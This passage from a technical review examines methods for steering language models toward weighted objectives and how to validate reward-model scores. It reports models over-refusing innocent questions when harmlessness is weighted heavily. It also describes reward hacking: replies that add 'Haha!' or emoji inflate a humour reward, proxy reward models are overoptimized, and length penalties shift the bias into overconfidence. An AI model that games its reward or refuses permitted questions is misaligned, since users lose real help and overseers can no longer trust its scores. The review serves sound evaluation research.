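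The functions don't have to be weighted sums, which is useful because some compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the middle result in the example scored 0.6 and 0.45 instead of 0.7 and 0.6. It would still be on the Pareto front, but at every weight at least one of the other two results would have a higher weighted sum. If the scores were multiplied instead, the middle result would rank first, with 0.27 against 0.18 and 0.24.

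Twelve people compared UC-MOA's replies with those of Rewards-in-Context on five requests for humour and useful content, and preferred UC-MOA's in 46 of 60 votes. UC-MOA changes both the utility functions and the way the prompt expresses them, so the result doesn't show that the tokens caused the improvement. Testing this would have required a version with the same functions but with numbers instead of tokens in the prompt.

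Cheng and colleagues also checked obedience directly. They requested the ninth function on a task that trades harmlessness against humour, and its average normalised utility was 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for the other nine. This is the right kind of test, but they report it for only one token. The ninth function might score highest whichever token the prompt contains, so its score should also be compared with its scores under the other tokens.

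MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how it picks each token. It runs the model several times in parallel, once with no preferences in the prompt and once with each objective. If "be funny" makes a token more likely, that token counts as serving humour, by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Adding these up over the response so far gives a running total $R_k$ for each objective. MATO then adjusts the user's weights $w_k^0$:

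$$w_k=\frac{w_k^0\,e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^0\,e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

Objectives that have fallen behind get more weight, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to what the user asked for. If helpfulness and humour start at 50% each and their totals reach 2 and 1, humour's weight rises to 73% when $\tau=1$. MATO combines the models' predictions using these weights, then amplifies the difference between the result and the unprompted model's prediction.

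Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the totals aren't guaranteed to be comparable across objectives. MATO is also slower than a plain prompt, which took 0.06 seconds per token. With four objectives, MATO took 0.12 seconds per token when the runs were parallel and 0.24 when they weren't.

### Which scorers trained and tested the models

A model can learn to please the reward models that train it, so it matters whether the test used different ones.

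| Method | Source of training signal | Scorers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MetaAligner | Labels from reward models, GPT-4 or human experts, depending on the dataset | GPT-4 as a judge |
| MO-ODPO | PaLM 2 reward models | The same models, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a judge |
| UC-MOA | For dialogue, two GPT-2 reward models (helpfulness, harmlessness) and a humour classifier | The same models, and 12 people |
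| MAESTRO | For dialogue, the same three as UC-MOA | The same models, and new ones for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| MATO | None | For weights, the same helpfulness model and humour classifier; for stated preferences, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges |

When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with new reward models, MAESTRO kept its lead, but the results for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply. The new scores also revealed a fault in every method on one dataset. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt, and the original harmlessness model gave these refusals high scores. For MO-ODPO, Gemini's judgments agreed with the reward models' scores, with win rates 3 to 15% higher than those of the alternatives.

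Nobody has rescored MAESTRO's humour results in this way, although the humour classifier gives higher scores to brief, casual replies and MAESTRO's prompt describes humour in similar terms. UC-MOA, MAESTRO and the MATO experiment on weights all use this classifier, so their agreement about humour is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

### Models that were only prompted

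Most users can't retrain the model they use, so tests of models without this training give the most direct evidence of whether models follow stated objectives. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report testing such a model with different objectives in its prompt. The other three studies include a prompted model.

Lee and colleagues gave MAESTRO's prompts to the Llama 2 model as it was before reinforcement learning. Changing the objective weights barely changed its scores. The MAESTRO models' scores covered a range four to five times as wide, even though those models had trained on a different pair of objectives from the one tested. Lee and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to follow a stated preference, whatever the objectives.

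That conclusion may go too far, because both pairs included helpfulness. Humour and helpfulness scores also had a correlation of −0.43 before training, so a model that had only learned to raise or lower helpfulness would have changed its humour scores too. Testing on a pair that shared no objective with the first would settle this.

Luo and colleagues found that prompting had a much larger effect in newer models. The table shows GPT-4o's average grades (out of 5) in their test with four equally weighted preferences per question.

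| Model | No preferences in prompt | Preferences in prompt | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.81 | 4.24 | 4.63 |

Simply stating the preferences in the prompt produced between about half and 85% of MATO's total improvement. The prompted model's average fell from 4.31 with two preferences to 2.97 with ten, and MATO's fell almost as far, from 4.33 to 3.15.

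The two studies used models of different ages and different forms of request, so either difference could explain why prompting worked so much better in the second. But the newer models also gave poor control when the prompt stated numerical weights, which suggests that the numbers are at least part of the problem. Models that haven't been trained to follow weights can apparently follow an instruction like "be funny" much better than one like "be 30% funny".

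In *MetaAligner*, Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B to refine its own answers, and GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers. On harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, the average win rate was about 68% for the original answers, 74% after self-refinement and 88% after revision by a model trained to revise answers. On the four objectives from the other test, the figures were about 37%, 58% and 64%. Prompting alone achieved about a third of the trained reviser's gain on the first set and about three quarters on the second. Humour accounts for much of the difference between the sets, since self-refinement raised its win rate from 59% to only 69%, while the trained reviser raised it to 88%.

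## Whether a higher reward score means the objective was achieved

A higher humour score alone doesn't show that the replies got funnier. The score can also rise because the replies got shorter, because they contain "haha", or because the language model learned in training what this particular reward model scores highly.

Part of the problem cancels out. Suppose a reward model adds $b$ to the humour score for every word a reply saves, whether or not the reply is funny. Then

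$$\text{measured gain}=\text{true gain}+b\times\text{words saved}+\text{random error}$$

If "be funny" doesn't change the length of the replies, the middle term is zero, and the biased reward model still measures the gain correctly. But many requests do change length, tone or layout, and averaging over many replies reduces only the random error, not the middle term.

### Scorers that make mistakes

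*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and language-model judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the task is to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. Reward models had been trained on prompts from the original RewardBench, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* notes that the developers of Skywork-Reward, a popular reward model, removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with those prompts.

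The test covers factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties, which are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If a model scores "red" two points above "green" when both are equally good, a two-point gain elsewhere is little evidence that an answer is better.

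| Scorer | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 76.5% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% |

ArmoRM, which scored 89% on the original RewardBench, scores 66.5% here. The best scores have risen slowly since. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0% for a language-model judge that looks up rubrics and runs checks before it decides, and 86.0% when the judge also had material prepared for each question.

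A scorer with a good average may still be poor at judging whether responses follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well scorers rank responses by instruction following. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. A Skywork V2 reward model with 8 billion parameters, from the same series as the leader in the table, averaged 0.13, while Gemini-3-Flash as a judge averaged 0.51. On instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, they scored 0.04 and 0.49. Another Skywork model had matched the judges on RMGAP, where the prompts only imply a preference, so the series may struggle mainly with explicit constraints.

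Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, covering maths, code, general knowledge and following instructions. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the models' average benchmark scores. This is encouraging for tests of stated objectives, which also compare responses to one question. But humour is not one of the benchmark's six areas, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can recognise a joke.

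Random mistakes make a language model look less responsive than it is. Suppose 92% of replies to "be funny" really are funnier than a baseline reply, and the reward model picks the funnier of two replies 75% of the time. If its mistakes have nothing to do with which prompt produced the reply, it will favour the requested reply in

$$0.92\times0.75+0.08\times0.25=71\%$$

of pairs. Mistakes of this kind shrink a gain but can't create one.

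One remedy is to set aside the comparisons where the reward model's scores are least certain. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. Its accuracy on helpfulness pairs rose from 81% to 88% when the 30% of pairs with the hardest scores to separate were dropped. The dropped pairs are probably the close calls, though, so a gain computed on the rest will tend to look too large. It is safer to report the gain both with and without them.

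### Length, and what replaces it

RM-Bench, the test with the Schrödinger's cat answers, measures how far style misleads a reward model. In its easy pairs the right answer is also the more elaborate one, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is. Guessing gets 50%. These figures come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026):

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
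|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The second model did worse than chance on the hard pairs. The last model, which was trained on a much larger set of comparisons, is hardly affected, so choosing a newer reward model removes much of this problem.

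The other common remedy, correcting the scores for length, can make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in a reply. The average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. This is probably because dropping a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" shortens a reply, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

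When a reward is corrected for length, optimization can favor another feature instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. The same correction can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, while every benchmark result stays the same. Researchers can tell the cases apart by using the corrected reward to select responses or train a model, then measuring the true quality of the resulting responses along with features nobody corrected, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included this evidence.

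Their re-test of an existing length correction is relevant even when no model is being trained. Across all responses to a standard set of prompts, the correction cut the average correlation strength between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now gave longer responses lower scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A requested gain compares replies to the same question, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one. The verbosity correction built into ArmoRM also relies on a reference dataset, so anyone who uses it should check it question by question on the replies being tested.

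### Finding out what a reward model rewards

A researcher can correct only for features they have thought of. Obj-Disco, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tries to find the others. It breaks a reward signal into a weighted combination of objectives stated in plain language. It needs a language model that trained on the reward, with copies saved along the way, and it works in rounds:

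1. Find prompts for which the objectives found so far explain the rewards worst.
2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Have language-model judges score responses on each suggested objective, and pick the one that best explains the remaining reward.
4. Keep it only if a panel of judges can score it consistently from its description and its average follows a smooth trend over training.

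The case study used a GPT-2 reward model meant to measure helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded specific, clear advice (weight 0.35), longer responses (0.27), and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). UC-MOA and MAESTRO also used a GPT-2 helpfulness model, so their helpfulness results may partly reflect length or permissiveness too.

To check such a list, the researchers trained a fresh model on the discovered objectives alone and scored it with the original reward. It consistently scored over 90% as high as a model trained on the original reward. If these are raw scores, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio depends on where the reward's arbitrary zero is set. A test with people gives more modest support. They saw a response from the model trained on the original reward and picked the most similar of four other responses.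 They chose the Obj-Disco model's response 35.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model before training.

Obj-Disco also misses misaligned objectives, reporting one in only 59% of the case study's 34 runs. Asking a language model to name the objectives in one go never found any, while checking a hand-written list of 15 suspected objectives found one in 44% of runs. Such a list is a reasonable low-effort substitute for a researcher who has no training copies. The researcher can write down everything the humour model might be rewarding, score the replies on each, and see which scores track the humour score.

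### Scores for different objectives that move together

A score for one quality is not selective if it changes merely because another quality changed. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on human comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. The models trained on both correctly judged only about 57% to 62% of the comparisons that at least one model trained on a single quality had judged correctly, which supports using separate reward models.

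Separate reward models aren't independent either. On easy pairs from a helpfulness benchmark, the harmlessness models scored the better response higher only 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On innocent questions that sound dangerous, they scored the proper answer above a refusal 6% of the time. In effect, their scores measure evasiveness as well as harmlessness. If the instruction "be harmless" makes replies vaguer, the harmlessness score rises and the helpfulness score falls, so the change counts twice toward selectivity.

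Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. For each objective, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation, and nearly half were the same for both objectives. Some of that overlap may come from neurons that are active on any text. More convincingly, when they copied the shared neurons' activations into a model trained on both objectives, activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model pushed its choices in opposite directions. These are very small models trained on one dataset, but larger ones can have the same problem by design. ArmoRM, for example, computes all 19 scores from one shared representation of the response.

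A researcher can measure the overlap by editing replies. Suppose they add jokes to some baseline replies without changing the facts, and the correctness score drops by 0.2 for every point the humour score gains. In the running example, "be funny" raised humour by 2.0 and lowered correctness by 0.5. The scorer alone would account for 0.4 of that drop, which leaves a real loss of about 0.1. Correcting for this lowers selectivity from 2.25 to 2.05. The correction assumes the effects add up, which is more plausible for small changes than for large ones.

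### Scores that a model can exploit

The classic experiment on exploitation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In it, a "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement, and smaller "proxy" reward models learn from its labels. As a language model is pushed towards higher proxy scores, its gold score rises at first, then levels off and falls. For picking the best of $n$ responses, the gold score follows

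$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the model's responses from its usual ones, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit, and $\beta$ is the rate at which exploitation reduces that benefit. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Because $d$ grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.2 for ten to 1.9 for a hundred and 2.4 for a thousand, modest selection does limited harm unless the reward model is poor. Larger language models gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models.

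*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends the law to account for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The extended law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Both studies treat a reward model's scores as the truth, so they can't show what people would have thought of the responses.

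Humour shows exploitation clearly because it is hard to define. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to build an automatic humour reward for models chatting about office tasks. One version rewarded surprise. It predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then used a model that turns text into numbers to compare them with the real reply. A real reply passed if it was far from the ordinary one and closer to the one with a twist. This version passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. A fluency check caught the nonsense, but the combined reward also rejected some witty replies, and Larson abandoned it.

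The other version had a language model continue the conversation as the listener, and scored each reply by the probability that the listener would start by laughing. Adding "Haha!" to a reply, with no new joke, typically multiplied that probability by nearly 600. On turns after the other speaker had laughed, that laughter alone raised the score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larson then removed both speakers' laughter from the text that the listener model read. Adding "Haha!", "lol" or something similar no longer raised the probability, but three emoji and "xD", which the filter didn't recognise, still multiplied it by roughly 80 to 270. These additions were deliberate tests, but the trained model rarely used the unfiltered symbols, and there is no sign that it learned they raised the probability.

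The overall reward score can also rise when the objective hasn't been met. After the final training run, it rose by 0.09, and the number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The humour component rose by only 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance, and it missed the target again in two repeat evaluations. The clearest change was that fewer conversations broke basic rules such as staying on topic. Someone who saw only the overall score might have mistaken this for an improvement in humour.

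### Testing with the reward model used in training

A model may score well on the reward models used to train it and much worse on others, as Rewards-in-Context did, but this doesn't always happen. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several methods for training models to be accurate, and scores each method's answers with every method's reward. Only two methods had an advantage on their own reward, and one had it only because the other methods' answers failed that reward's format check. On another reward, the untrained model scored higher than the model trained with that reward. The rewards' results also differed from one another and from those of factuality benchmarks, since several of the rewards gave higher scores for length, format or brevity. A held-out reward therefore needs checking as much as the original, because it isn't necessarily better.

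A reward model used to check another's scores also has to differ from it in more than size and developer. The INF-ORM reward model in the RewardBench 2 table is nearly nine times the size of the first Skywork 8B model and has a different developer, but the two share some of their training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Which problems affect a prompted model

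A model that is only prompted never trains on the scores used in the test, so it can't have adapted to them. The reward model's mistakes, length bias and overlapping scores still affect the results. Length is probably the first thing to check, since "be funny" and "be brief" can lead to responses of very different lengths.

Exploitation of the reward model is mainly a concern with trained models, but it also arises when the best of many replies or wordings is picked by reward score. The shortfall is therefore more vulnerable to exploitation than the requested gain is. A prompt can also produce an exploit by accident. For example, a model told to be funny may well write "Haha!" because funny text often contains it.

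Using the same reward model for training and testing is in principle a problem only for language models trained on it, but companies rarely say which reward models they used to train their products. ArmoRM's truthfulness score was also trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it isn't a fully independent test of a GPT model.

For trained models, readers should treat a score from the reward model used in training as a check that training ran properly, and use other evidence to judge whether the model achieved the objective. For prompted models, the reward score is reasonable evidence that the model achieved the objective if it passes the checks below.

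### A validation procedure

The first check is to score the outputs with a second reward model for each objective. This model should come from a different developer, have a different base model and training data, and not have been used to train the language model or choose the best sample. If the humour gain is 2.0 standard deviations on the first scorer and 0.3 on the second, the 2.0 shouldn't be the headline figure. If an objective has only one reward model, a language-model judge can serve as the second scorer.

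The next step is to compare replies of similar length, by pairing replies to "be funny" with baseline replies to the same question whose word counts are within about 10%, and recomputing the win rate. If the funny replies are all much shorter, few pairs will match, but new baseline replies can be sampled with an instruction such as "answer in about 40 words". This method can't test whether replies meet an objective of brevity, but a word count measures that directly. Matching on length may also change other features. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter, so confidence and flattery are worth checking in the matched pairs too.

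Then edit 50 or so baseline replies by hand, changing one quality at a time, and see which scores move:

| Edit | Humour score should | Correctness score should |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a neutral sentence for a joke of the same length | Rise | Stay the same |
| Change one fact | Stay the same | Fall |
| Add "Haha!" | Barely change | Stay the same |
| Shuffle the words | Fall | Fall |

A humour model that fails on the third or fourth row can't support a claim about humour until it is fixed or replaced. When the movement in the wrong column is smaller, its size is the correction for overlapping scores.

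Finally, people can rate a random subset. They should see the question and two replies in random order, without the instruction, the scores or the model's name, and say which reply is funnier. One rater per pair isn't enough. Wang and colleagues found that people's helpfulness ratings of the same response differed by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for 43% of the responses in one dataset. People are unlikely to agree more about humour, so five raters per pair would be sensible.

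The human ratings can also be used to correct the full set of scores. For example, a reward model might favour the requested reply in 92% of 1,000 pairs. In a random sample of 200 of those pairs, the model favours the requested reply in 91%, but a majority of raters favours it in only 70%. Subtracting the 21-point difference from 92% gives an estimate of 71% for all 1,000 pairs, with a margin of error of roughly seven points. If the human figure is close to 50%, it helps to check how often the raters agreed with one another before concluding that the request failed. Mostly agreeing that neither reply is funnier is an answer, but if the raters split at random, the question may need to be clearer.
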